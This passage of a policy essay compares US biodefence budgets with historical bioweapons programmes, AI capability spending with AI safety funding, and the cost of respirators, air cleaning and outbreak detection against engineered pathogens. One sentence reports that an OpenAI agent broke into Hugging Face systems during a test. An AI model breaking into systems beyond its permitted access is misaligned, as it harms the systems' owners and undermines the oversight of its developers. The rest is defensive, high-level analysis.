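The administration proposed a 19 per cent cut for 2026, but Congress enacted a rise of nearly 3 per cent, which roughly kept up with inflation. Congress also exceeded the president's requests for other programmes. The Congressional Research Service (2026) calculates that the act funding the health, labour and education departments provided 29.9 per cent more than he had requested.

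The multiyear budget understates the proposed cuts. Its total for the 2026 request is $6.7 billion, the same as in 2025, but that includes about $1.7 billion for NIH pandemic research that the agency's officials judged necessary and the president had not requested. Without that money, the request is about $5 billion, a quarter less than in 2025.

In 2026 the administration partly reversed course. Its 2027 request for the stockpile is $188 million higher than its 2026 request, but still below what Congress had enacted. The request for BARDA barely changed, once we account for about $105 million in staff costs that moved to another budget line. The largest increase, $317 million, is for a line called "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense", but most of it would pay for storing drug ingredients and making more medicines in the United States. That would help in any emergency that disrupts imports,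 but would do little specifically against a new pathogen. The request would also end the $240 million programme that helps hospitals prepare. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged the president to restore the White House's own biodefence capacity.

In July 2026 the agencies estimated that they would need $53.5 billion over the three years from 2027, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. Funding at the level of the 2026 request would provide $20 billion over those years. The extra money Congress gave BARDA and the stockpile would close only about $2 billion of the gap if it continued.

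However, these agencies estimated the need without having to weigh it against anything else the government might buy. Furmanski's warning about older threat assessments also applies here. Worst-case estimates have often served the people making them, whose careers and funding depended on the danger. The $53.5 billion estimate may still be right, but a funder should ask what each part of it would achieve. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the document offers no cohesive plan.

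### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

A newer kind of defensive budget consists largely of access to AI. In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation that will use advanced AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes funding of up to £300 million, in three parts:

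- The government provides £100 million.
- OpenAI provides £100 million in computing power and credits for using its models, along with access to its most capable relevant models.
- Anthropic provides up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will also collaborate, but the announcement does not give a monetary value for their help.

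The £300 million is not equivalent to £300 million in cash. A company can value credits at the price it charges customers, which may be well above what it costs to provide them. How much of the help the lab can use matters more for the defence. Credits don't pay for laboratory tests, clinical trials or factories, and if those limit progress, many of the credits may go unused. If the lab used only half of what the companies offer, the real total would be £200 million. But early access to a model that outsiders can't buy might be worth more than its nominal price.

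The announcement does not say how long the money must last. Spread over five years, the public part would be £20 million a year, or roughly 3 per cent of what the United States spends on the four threats. The lab's remit also covers natural outbreaks, so not all of this money counts as defence against attack. The programme's value will depend on whether AI makes the much larger biodefence budgets elsewhere more productive.

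### What the comparison can and cannot prove

The next table divides annual American biodefence spending by the average annual cost of each weapons programme, all in 2025 dollars. The first two rows use 2025 budgets. The last row uses the government-wide total for 2022, which is about $13.3 billion after adjusting for inflation.

| Spending counted as defence | Aum Shinrikyo | Iraq | United States | Soviet Union |
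|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four threats, $0.9 billion | 240 | 20 | 3 | 0.3–1 |
| Health department countermeasures, $6.7 billion | 1,800 | 150 | 23 | 2–8 |
| All federal biodefence, $13.3 billion | 3,500 | 300 | 45 | 4–17 |

Every ratio is about fifteen times as large under the widest definition of defence as under the narrowest. An advocate of more spending can truthfully say that the United States spends less on defence against biological weapons than the Soviet Union may have spent on making them, while a critic can truthfully say that it outspends a terrorist group by more than 3,000 to 1. A funder interested in engineered pandemics should start from the narrow row and add only the general programmes that would work against a new pathogen.

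None of these figures is a cost ratio, because most of the attackers' spending went to efforts that failed. They help estimate the budgets A and D in the contest function, but not k, the attacker's advantage per unit of spending. If defenders outspend an attacker 240 to 1, the attacker's chance of success is less than 2 per cent with a fourfold advantage and 81 per cent with a thousandfold advantage. Nobody has measured k for engineered pathogens, so defenders could be behind even if they spend far more than attackers.

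Defence's lead in spending is smaller than it looks because the attacker chooses the pathogen, and a countermeasure may not work against it. Anthrax vaccine, for example, protects only against anthrax. In 2025 the health department spent about $219 million on anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person. BARDA's main budget line for countermeasures that work against many threats received $87 million. The 2026 request would have cut that line to $43 million, while the agencies estimated the need for 2027 at $4.9 billion. That estimate may be inflated, but the priorities look wrong if the main worry is a pathogen nobody has seen before.

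Little US biodefence spending goes toward stopping attackers before they have a weapon. FAS's *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* reports that only 2 per cent of spending in those years aimed to prevent other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. In the 2023 budget request, the Office of Management and Budget listed $264 million for prevention, again about 2 per cent, although its summary gives the share as 6 per cent. The listed amount may understate prevention spending, since intelligence agencies' budgets are classified.

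Some of the spending may also have been poor value. The Center for Public Integrity (2001) criticised the Army-run research programme of the early 1990s, in which the dozen best-funded in-house researchers each received more than $1 million a year. Together they published 19 articles in the open literature in 1991. Publications are a crude measure of a defensive programme, but taxpayers had few others. Today's programmes have produced more visible results. By March 2026, BARDA had supported 110 products or uses that regulators had approved or cleared, up from 86 in January 2024. These approvals are achievements, but an approved drug reduces the risk from an attack only if it works against the pathogen used and reaches people in time.

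Leitenberg (2019) doubts that the threat justifies so much attention. Infections that patients catch in American hospitals kill an estimated 99,000 people a year, while bioterrorism killed no Americans in the twentieth century and has killed five since. This is a fair objection to spending on small attacks, but it is weaker against spending on pandemics, because a rare catastrophe's absence over a few decades is little evidence of how likely it is. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an engineered pandemic that would kill a million Americans, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. A government willing to pay $5 million to save a life should then be willing to pay $5 billion a year to eliminate the risk. Spending $0.9 billion a year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about a fifth.

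Whether biodefence spending reduces biological risk is unknown. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* put American spending on health security at almost $13 billion in 2017 and identified no quantitative assessment of how much this had reduced the chance of bioterrorism, biological warfare or natural pandemics. It also cited a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20 per cent of pandemics. Even after inflation, that is less than the United States spends each year on countermeasures. The estimate is rough, and stronger health systems may be less effective against an attacker who releases a pathogen in many places at once, but it lets funders compare the expected reduction in risk with the cost.

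## Spending on AI capabilities and on protection from them

Biological weapons and biodefence have separate budgets, but money spent on making AI models more capable makes them more useful to both attackers and defenders, so it is much less clear which spending to count on each side. On any reasonable definition, companies invest far more in AI than the total spent on making it safe. People who want more spent on protection often cite this gap, but it is less useful than it appears for deciding where to spend additional money.

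### What companies spend on capabilities

The largest figure is capital spending on data centres, chips and other infrastructure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists the plans for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent), about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These add up to about $740 billion, roughly three-quarters of US defence spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

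Most of this spending doesn't go into building the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. About half of Google's computing power went to its cloud business, which rents much of it to other companies. In mid-2025, Meta used around half of its own to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Capital spending also overstates what the companies use up in a year, because the equipment it buys lasts for years.

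Spending on model research is a fairer comparison. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). About $19 billion of that was for research and development, according to 财联社 (Cailian Press, 2026), a Chinese financial news service. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Most of the rest probably went to staff, many of them researchers. Together, the two companies therefore spent roughly $23 billion to $26 billion on research.

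The 2026 figures will be much higher. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent about $3 billion in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, though that figure includes other infrastructure. If Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third, the two companies will spend nearly $80 billion on computing in 2026.

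The share of that spent on research is a guess. At Anthropic the share was 60 per cent in 2025, but paid use has grown very quickly since then, so the figure used here is half, or $40 billion for the two companies. Epoch AI estimates that the other three developers together had somewhat more computing power than these two at the end of 2025. If they spend about as much on research, the total for all five is around $80 billion, excluding salaries, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. This spending overlaps with the $740 billion, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

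### What funders spend on protection

The best recent count of grants is in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who want to give or receive funding in the field.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 2 |
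| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Seven others | about $60 million | about $90 million | 16 |
| Total | about $550 million | about $1,800 million | 109 |

Many of these figures are best guesses. The 2025 figure leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) doesn't publish. The Longview forecast is double the figure for the first half of the year. Some money appears twice because one funder gives it to another to pass on. Even so, the total has probably tripled in a year, and one organisation supplies more than half of it.

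The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has pledged to give away $1 billion within a year, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026). The pledge covers life sciences, jobs and the economy, community programmes and "AI resilience". Only the last is mainly about protection, so the total can't be read as spending on protection from AI. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes one set of grants that puts more than $125 million into scientific datasets for medical research, which may be an excellent use of the money but doesn't protect anyone from AI.

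The count of grants omits safety work inside AI companies, which may be the largest item. *Safety Spending at Scale*, an undated wiki page, gives a rough guess of $400 million to $700 million at the leading companies in 2025, and another $100 million to $200 million from governments. The page is weak evidence, partly because its figure for philanthropic spending, $150 million to $250 million, is less than half of what the funders' bulletin found for that year.

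The government figure is at least plausible. In 2023, Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2024, Congress allowed the American equivalent up to $10 million.

The company figure could be badly wrong. If the five developers spend 1 per cent of an $80 billion research budget on safety, that is $800 million, close to the wiki's guess. At 5 per cent, it would be $4 billion, more than twice the total of all the grants in the table.

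Companies also pledge help to defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in September 2026 to help protect essential services from cyberattack. The commitment consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's models, training, technical support and partnerships, so its cash cost to the company may be well below $1 billion. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is also funded partly in kind, with £300 million of public money and company credits.

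### How large the gap is

The table compares these sums for 2026. The middle row adds the top of the wiki's ranges for company and government work. The bottom row adds the Daybreak pledge and the British lab's funding, generously assuming the recipients will use all of it this year.

| What counts as protection | Amount | Capital spending ($740 billion) | Model research ($80 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
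| Narrow: safety grants | $1.8 billion | 410 to 1 | 44 to 1 |
| Middle: plus company and government safety work | $2.7 billion | 270 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| Wide: plus pledges to defenders | $4.1 billion | 180 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

The ratio of 410 to 1 compares the cost of buildings and chips with the cost of research. The right-hand column is a closer comparison because it sets research against research, at least in the first two rows. If companies really devoted 5 per cent of their research to safety, the middle ratio in that column would be about 13 to 1.

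Some spending also serves both purposes. The wiki counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety work. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they rate highly. This makes the model less likely to produce abuse or dangerous instructions, but also much better at doing what customers ask, so a company would pay for it even if it cared nothing about safety. Counting all of this spending as protection therefore understates the gap, though leaving it all out would ignore a real safety benefit and overstate the gap.

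### Why this is not an attacker's budget

In the contest function, A is what an attacker spends on an attack. Hardly any of the $740 billion is spent on attacks. Most AI computing serves people who want working software, answers to questions or somewhere to advertise. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, citing the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic's $5.6 billion of computing in the second quarter supported $11.6 billion of revenue.

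Spending on protection can also be compared with what attackers pay for AI. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion by August. If one dollar in every thousand came from people planning serious harm, which is an invented share, attackers would be spending about $105 million a year on AI. Even the narrow total for protection would be 17 times as large. The ratio can therefore be 410 to 1 against defenders or 17 to 1 in their favour, depending on the comparison.

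The second figure is misleading too, because an attacker who pays $200 for a subscription gets the benefit of research that cost billions. It makes more sense to treat capability research as something that multiplies what both sides can do with their own money. If AI multiplies the attacker's effort by a and the defender's by d, the earlier formula becomes

p = kaA / (kaA + dD)

If the attacker has a fourfold advantage (k = 4) and 1 unit of attack faces 40 of defence, the attacker's chance of success is 9 per cent without AI. If AI makes both sides five times as effective, the chance stays at 9 per cent. If AI makes attackers five times as effective but defenders only twice as effective, the chance rises to 20 per cent.

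On this view, the size of the research budget matters less than who can use the results. Protection can raise d, which is the purpose of giving hospitals or water companies subsidised models. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the same approach in biology, where the company offers a specialised model to vetted developers and American government partners. Protection can also lower a, for instance through safeguards that stop a model from helping to write an exploit. In the last example, safeguards that halve the attackers' gain from 5 to 2.5 would cut their chance of success from 20 to 11 per cent.

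Neither approach has to match the cost of the original research, because a defender who uses an existing model benefits from the billions already spent on it, just as the attacker does. That is the best reason to think a few billion dollars of protection could matter beside $80 billion of research, though it doesn't guarantee that a few billion will be enough.

### Threats that nobody paid for

People who worry about the gap can fairly reply that a model can become dangerous without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. The companies were trying to build models that were good at science, and that skill also made the models more dangerous. The threat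 therefore grew even though no attacker's budget had grown.

Sometimes there is no human attacker. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, during a test, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In a case like this, the developer's research budget is much closer to being the attacker's budget, because it paid for the skills the agent used.

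A model that can attack doesn't necessarily do so, and developers can spend money on making harmful behaviour rarer. Suppose that AI agents carry out a billion tasks a year and do something seriously harmful in one out of every 10 million, which comes to 100 incidents a year. If use grows tenfold, the rate has to fall to one in 100 million to keep the number of incidents the same. It has to fall further to keep total harm the same if more capable agents do more damage each time. Protection therefore has to improve as capabilities spread, but its budget may not have to grow by the same proportion, since a single change in training might cut the rate tenfold while years of work might barely reduce it.

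Research at the leading companies also makes it cheaper for others to follow, because competitors who know which experiments worked can run many fewer of their own. The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, is a small part of the cost of developing it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took about $500 million of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The rest went mainly on experiments and on models that OpenAI never released.

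Denain and Wu looked at two smaller Chinese companies for signs that followers need fewer experiments. Final training runs took 23 per cent of research computing at MiniMax, which fits that idea, but the share at Z.ai was only 12 per cent. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to train on. Three companies are too few to settle how much followers save. If they save a lot, though, safeguards at the leading companies protect less than the spending on them would suggest, because a follower can copy the abilities without the safeguards.

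### What the gap implies for the next dollar

The usual argument for spending more on protection is that it gets a tiny share of the money and the best opportunities in a neglected field are still open, so another dollar there should achieve a lot.

The value of the next dollar for AI safety depends on what the field already does and how much danger remains. Capability spending matters only through its effect on those two things, so the ratio of capability spending to safety spending doesn't by itself show whether safety needs more money. Households spend far more on furniture than on smoke alarms, but whether a house needs another alarm depends on how many it already has and how likely a fire is.

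A simple formula makes the argument more precise. Suppose each doubling of the safety budget S brings the same benefit, so that the total benefit is b × ln S. The next dollar is then worth

b / S

where b reflects how much is at stake and how easy the problem is to make progress on. A small S makes the next dollar valuable, as the argument from neglect claims. But if grants rise from $550 million to $1.8 billion in a year, the next dollar loses more than two-thirds of its value unless b has grown in the meantime. It may well have, given how quickly the models have improved. A funder who relies on neglect still needs this year's budget, because last year's would overstate the return threefold.

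The formula also assumes that somebody can use the money. The 109 people in the bulletin's count would have to give away more than $16 million each in 2026, and at the OpenAI Foundation the figure is $125 million each. Coefficient Giving's published grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, so it would need about 560 worthwhile projects of that size to spend $1 billion. It could make larger grants instead, and some organisations can use them. FAR.AI, a research group founded in 2022, raised more than $30 million from several funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The increase in grants since 2025 would pay for about 40 awards of that size if enough equally good groups existed.

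A lack of good projects can cancel the advantage of funding a neglected field. Suppose a dollar that reaches a good safety project does ten times as much good as the funder's best alternative, and a dollar that reaches a bad one does nothing. Safety spending then does twice as much good as the alternative if one dollar in five reaches a good project, but only half as much if one in twenty does. Funders can raise that share by paying to train researchers and to hire people who can judge their work, though neither produces results quickly.

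Money can be spent faster on computing power than on hiring. A billion dollars is more than half of this year's expected grants, yet it would cover only about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Some safety research needs experiments on large models, but outside groups can rarely afford many of them and have to bid against AI companies for computing power. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent this year, so a fixed grant for computing bought 23 per cent less. Companies also bid up the pay of researchers, and Meta has offered top AI researchers enormous pay packages. Capability spending therefore affects the return on protection, partly by making protection more expensive.

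A funder also has to ask what would happen without the grant. Companies have commercial reasons to stop their models from embarrassing them in front of customers, so a grant for that work may only save them money. They have weaker reasons to publish their models' worst failures, or to protect a small hospital that will never be a profitable customer. A grant for independent testing, or for an engineer to help the hospital use a model it could not otherwise run, is more likely to pay for work that would not happen anyway.

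## Choosing defences against engineered pathogens

Biodefence funders can choose some defences that are far cheaper than vaccines and can work against pathogens nobody has seen before. Most people who study biodefence think biology favours attackers, but the figures behind that view mostly compare the price of a pathogen with the price of a vaccine.

### Why biology seems to favour attackers

Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, gave four reasons why biological weapons favour the attacker. A small amount can harm many people, the attacker can choose from many pathogens, surprise is easy, and most defences work against only one pathogen.

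Koblentz cited a 1969 United Nations estimate that causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre cost about $2,000 with conventional weapons and $1 with biological ones. Nobody knows how the UN calculated this, so it proves little. The comparisons with vaccines are more useful. Developing a vaccine for biodefence cost $300 million to $400 million and typically took eight to ten years, while turning a pathogen into a weapon took two or three. The United States had spent more than $250 million over six years vaccinating its soldiers against anthrax, but only 83,000 of 2.4 million had received the full course.

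A RAND study from August 2025, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, also concluded that attackers have the advantage. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises the five differences it found between the two sides:

- Pathogens spread by themselves, but people have to develop, test, make and distribute vaccines and drugs.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defending against it costs billions.
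- Attackers can pick one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or alter one, and defenders must prepare for all of them.
- Attackers can fail and try again, but one failure by the defenders could be a catastrophe.
- Defenders have more money and better laboratories, and they can work openly.

Only the last of these five differences favours defence, and it may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. The study set out to identify and describe the differences, not to measure them, so the four-to-one count doesn't show how large the attacker's advantage is. The point about failure holds for defences meant to stop an outbreak from starting, but it is too strong for defences that slow the spread, which can save many lives after the first defence has failed.

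Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, is most concerned about speed. He argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that much of the damage from an engineered pathogen will happen before anyone can organise detection, vaccination and treatment for a large population, so he expects prevention to remain the main protection until technology improves.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), thinks defenders can win, but his cost comparison strongly favours attackers. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after 2001, whereas a researcher had made horsepox, a similar virus, for about $100,000. That is a ratio of 10,000 to 1, or 1,000 to 1 if acquiring the skills and getting past controls raises the attacker's costs tenfold.

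This is not a cost ratio in the sense used so far, because an attacker who releases smallpox in a country with enough vaccine for everyone may well fail. The relevant cost is that of a pathogen the vaccine doesn't stop. That cost could also be low, which is the main reason to look for defences that don't depend on which pathogen the attacker chooses.

### The case for physical barriers

Snyder-Beattie says that people who call biology offence-dominant may mean either that attack is cheaper than defence or that attackers will get through however much the defender spends. He accepts the first claim. He thinks the second was true of nuclear weapons before missile defence but is not true of pathogens.

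His argument uses two thought experiments. In the first, an attacker and a defender can each release any substance they like into a box with one person inside, and the attacker probably wins. In the second, there are ten people in ten connected boxes, and the attacker can infect only the first. The defender may be unable to save that person, but can put up walls to protect the other nine. Real populations are more like the ten boxes, because a pathogen has to reach each new victim physically and can't get through a wall or a good filter. Heat, ultraviolet light and drying out destroy it because it is so small.

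Saturation is therefore at least possible, because the number of people who need clean air is finite, unlike the list of possible pathogens.

Snyder-Beattie's plan has four parts: protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and medical countermeasures. The first two are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until scientists produce a vaccine or drug. His team believes the plan could at least halve the risk of human extinction from biological catastrophe, but this is a judgement that nobody can test.

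Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view of the physical defences in a RAND report, *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*. They judged that defence was plausible against a fast-spreading lethal pathogen, one that spreads before symptoms appear, and one that persists in the environment. Open Philanthropy helped to fund the work, so it isn't fully independent support, although RAND says its donors have no influence over findings. Patel and colleagues also assumed a nearly worst-case pathogen and a nearly best-case response, with swift officials and wide public compliance, so their figures are for what equipment could achieve if people used it well.

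### What a reusable respirator would cost

The plan's main defence is the elastomeric respirator, a rubber-like mask with replaceable filters. Factories and building sites already use these masks. According to Snyder-Beattie, a good one removes about 99 per cent of particles, works for six months before its filters need changing, and lasts 20 years in storage. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, had paid about $50 for one. Snyder-Beattie is "reasonably confident" that large orders and a simpler design could cut the cost to $10.

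He also suggests stockpiling 30 million for Americans who would have to leave home in a catastrophe, such as power station and water workers. The table shows how the cost changes if the price is higher or the shelf life shorter than he hopes.

| Price and shelf life | Cost per person per year | 30 million workers, per year | 340 million people, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10, 20 years | $0.50 | $15 million | $170 million |
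| $50, 20 years | $2.50 | $75 million | $850 million |
| $50, 10 years | $5.00 | $150 million | $1.7 billion |

Stockpiling masks for essential workers is affordable even at the cost in the table's bottom row, which is about a sixth of what the United States spends on countermeasures for anthrax, smallpox, botulism and filoviruses. Whether it is affordable for the whole population depends heavily on the price. The table excludes the cost of warehouses, delivery and spare filters, and an outbreak lasting a year would require a second set of filters for each mask.

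The usual alternative is the disposable N95 mask. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the US released more than 85 million of them from its stockpile, according to the National Academies. If 30 million workers each used one a day, that supply would last less than three days. N95s may also provide too little protection. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis that found they would not keep indoor workers safe from a virus that spread like measles and was as deadly as the 1918 influenza.

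If two people both wear respirators that filter the air going in and out, each respirator cuts exposure by a factor of 100, and together they cut it by a factor of 10,000. Snyder-Beattie believes this would stop even measles. But that figure depends on both people keeping their respirators on. Someone who wears one for 90 per cent of the time they are exposed still breathes unfiltered air for the other 10 per cent, so the protection drops from a factor of 100 to about 9. If two people each do this, their combined protection is a factor of about 480 if they never have their respirators off at the same time, but only about 10 if they take them off together, for example at lunch.

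A safe place for workers to take off their respirators and eat could matter more than the quality of the filter. Koblentz noted a similar problem with earlier masks, which people have to remove to eat and drink, and which become uncomfortable and make it hard to talk. Snyder-Beattie concedes that health workers dislike elastomeric respirators, that condensation builds up inside, and that beards break the seal. He thinks the model he favours fits 90 per cent of faces without training, which would leave 3 million of 30 million workers with a poor fit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* suggests that steady government orders might lead to a respirator that needs no fit testing.

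### Cleaner air indoors

Cleaner air helps provide the safe places people need to take their masks off, and it also protects those who never wear one. Engineers measure air cleaning in *equivalent air changes per hour*. One equivalent air change removes or disinfects as many airborne particles as replacing a roomful of air with fresh air would. Patel and colleagues recommend equipment that provides 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour in every essential workplace, in addition to respirators for staff.

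In a room that already gets one air change an hour, this would raise the total to 3.5 and cut the amount of pathogen in the air by about 71 per cent. (This assumes that the air mixes evenly and that ventilation is the only thing that removes the pathogen.) The effect on infections depends on how heavy the exposure was to begin with. Patel and colleagues use the Wells–Riley model, in which the chance of infection is

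1 − e⁻ˣ

where x is the dose a person inhales, measured so that a dose of 1 infects 63 per cent of people. The table shows a very heavy exposure, with x at 5, for someone whose respirator removes 99 per cent of particles.

| Protection | Dose | Chance of infection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99% |
| Cleaner air | 1.4 | 76% |
| Respirator worn throughout | 0.05 | 5% |
| Both | 0.014 | 1.4% |

Cleaner air alone does little to protect someone who spends a whole shift beside a very infectious colleague. It helps much more when exposure is light. At a starting dose of 0.1, the same equipment cuts the risk from about 10 per cent to 3 per cent.

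Far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, might clean air much faster than fans and filters. In a 2022 experiment, British and American researchers continuously sprayed bacteria into a room-sized chamber. Five lamps cut the level in the air by 98 per cent, equivalent to the effect of 184 air changes an hour. This result may not hold in occupied buildings. A randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet units in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure, although a secondary analysis suggested about 12 per cent fewer. One likely reason is that the units were in shared areas, so residents could still infect each other elsewhere. Snyder-Beattie wants more studies of far-UVC and doubts that it could be everywhere within two years.

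Snyder-Beattie is more hopeful about the vapour of triethylene glycol, a chemical that the gas industry uses in bulk. Studies in the 1940s, some in military barracks, found that it cut airborne pathogens by a factor of up to 10,000. He expects a factor of only about 30 in a real building, where air leaks in and out. American industry already makes enough to treat all the country's industrial floor space. The remaining questions are how well the vapour works in ordinary buildings and whether breathing it for months is safe, and both are fairly cheap to study.

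### Getting the reproduction number below 1

Masks and clean air do not have to prevent every infection to shrink an outbreak. An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and two moderately effective measures may achieve this together when neither could alone.

Suppose the reproduction number is 3. One measure prevents 40 per cent of infections, which lowers it to 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Another prevents 50 per cent, which on its own lowers it to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If their effects multiply, using both lowers it to 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. For the last column of the table, suppose also that each round of infection takes five days and that the outbreak begins with a round of 1,000 new infections.

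| Measures | Reproduction number | Time until a round has 1 million new infections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 31 days |
| First only | 1.8 | 59 days |
| Second only | 1.5 | 85 days |
| Both | 0.9 | never |

With both measures, the 1,000 infections would lead to about 9,000 more before the outbreak ends. But that would take around eleven months, and people would have to keep up both measures throughout.

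The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the effects multiply, meaning that the second measure prevents half of the infections the first one misses. Suppose instead that half of all infections happen at home, and that both measures work only outside it. The first then prevents 80 per cent of infections outside the home and the second prevents all of them. Using both still leaves every infection at home, so the reproduction number is 1.5, the same as with the second measure alone. At the other extreme, if the two measures prevented entirely different infections, they would together prevent 90 per cent and reduce the reproduction number to 0.3.

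Compliance matters nearly as much. If the figures of 40 and 50 per cent assume that everyone cooperates, and each measure achieves only 70 per cent of its full effect, the reproduction number is 1.4. Both measures must achieve at least 94 per cent to keep it below 1. The calculation also assumes that people mix evenly and that the pathogen is no more infectious than expected. If the reproduction number started at 4, the two measures together would reduce it only to 1.2.

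Even so, the threshold helps a defender who is behind. The small improvements in defence discussed earlier had a large effect when they persuaded an attacker to give up. Reducing the reproduction number from 1.1 to 0.9 has a large effect whatever the attacker thinks, because the outbreak then shrinks instead of growing. It may also deter some attackers. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a RAND study from August 2026 treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. A country where outbreaks die out is a poor target for someone who wants to kill millions, though it might still attract someone satisfied with killing thousands.

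### Noticing an outbreak early

Stockpiled masks only help once someone has noticed the outbreak. Hospitals usually find new diseases when several patients have symptoms that doctors can't explain. This can work well. By Snyder-Beattie's account, Chinese laboratories had sequenced the Covid virus within about two weeks of the first cluster of cases. It fails when a disease looks like influenza or causes no symptoms for a long time. HIV, for example, spread for decades before anyone identified it.

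*Metagenomic sequencing* reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, uses it on wastewater from more than 20 places in the United States and has tried it on nasal swabs from travellers on Boston's subway. In one Missouri city, it found influenza C, a type that doctors rarely test for, at about the same level as the common influenza A.

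Detecting outbreaks earlier is expensive. In his 2025 interview, Snyder-Beattie said he expected that by the end of the year the system would be able to detect a new pathogen before it had infected 1 per cent of the population, which he called "not very good". Detection at 0.1 per cent would take about ten times as much sequencing. If infections double every three days, the extra sequencing gains 10 days, so an outbreak would reach half the population about 27 days after detection instead of 17. If infections double every 30 days, as they might with a silent disease, it gains 100 days. The extra sequencing is therefore much better value against slow, silent outbreaks than against fast ones.

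Patel and colleagues describe a far larger system that would read 145 billion short stretches of genetic material a day from the wastewater of ten major airports, and 16 million longer ones from 10,000 volunteers' swabs. An attacker might still use AI to redesign a pathogen so that its sequence looked unfamiliar. Snyder-Beattie thinks checking a sequence should be easier than designing one, so better AI should help defenders more than attackers. This is plausible, but it applies only to defenders who are running the checks.

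### Waiting for a vaccine

Vaccines and drugs are the only part of the plan that lets people go back to normal life. For Covid, the first large-scale vaccine approval in a Western country came 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence. Designing the vaccine took very little of that time, and the first volunteer received a trial dose after 65 days. Testing and building up production took most of the rest, so designing vaccines faster would not by itself save much time.

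Governments and vaccine funders now aim to develop a vaccine within 100 days, but even that might be too slow. Snyder-Beattie points out that the omicron variant of Covid infected about 80 per cent of China's population in six weeks. Physical defences therefore matter even if they fail to stop an outbreak, because slowing it gives more time to develop a vaccine. In the example above, a reproduction number of 1.5 would mean about 10 million infections by day 100, or 3 per cent of the American population. At 1.8, the outbreak would have reached a large part of the country by then.

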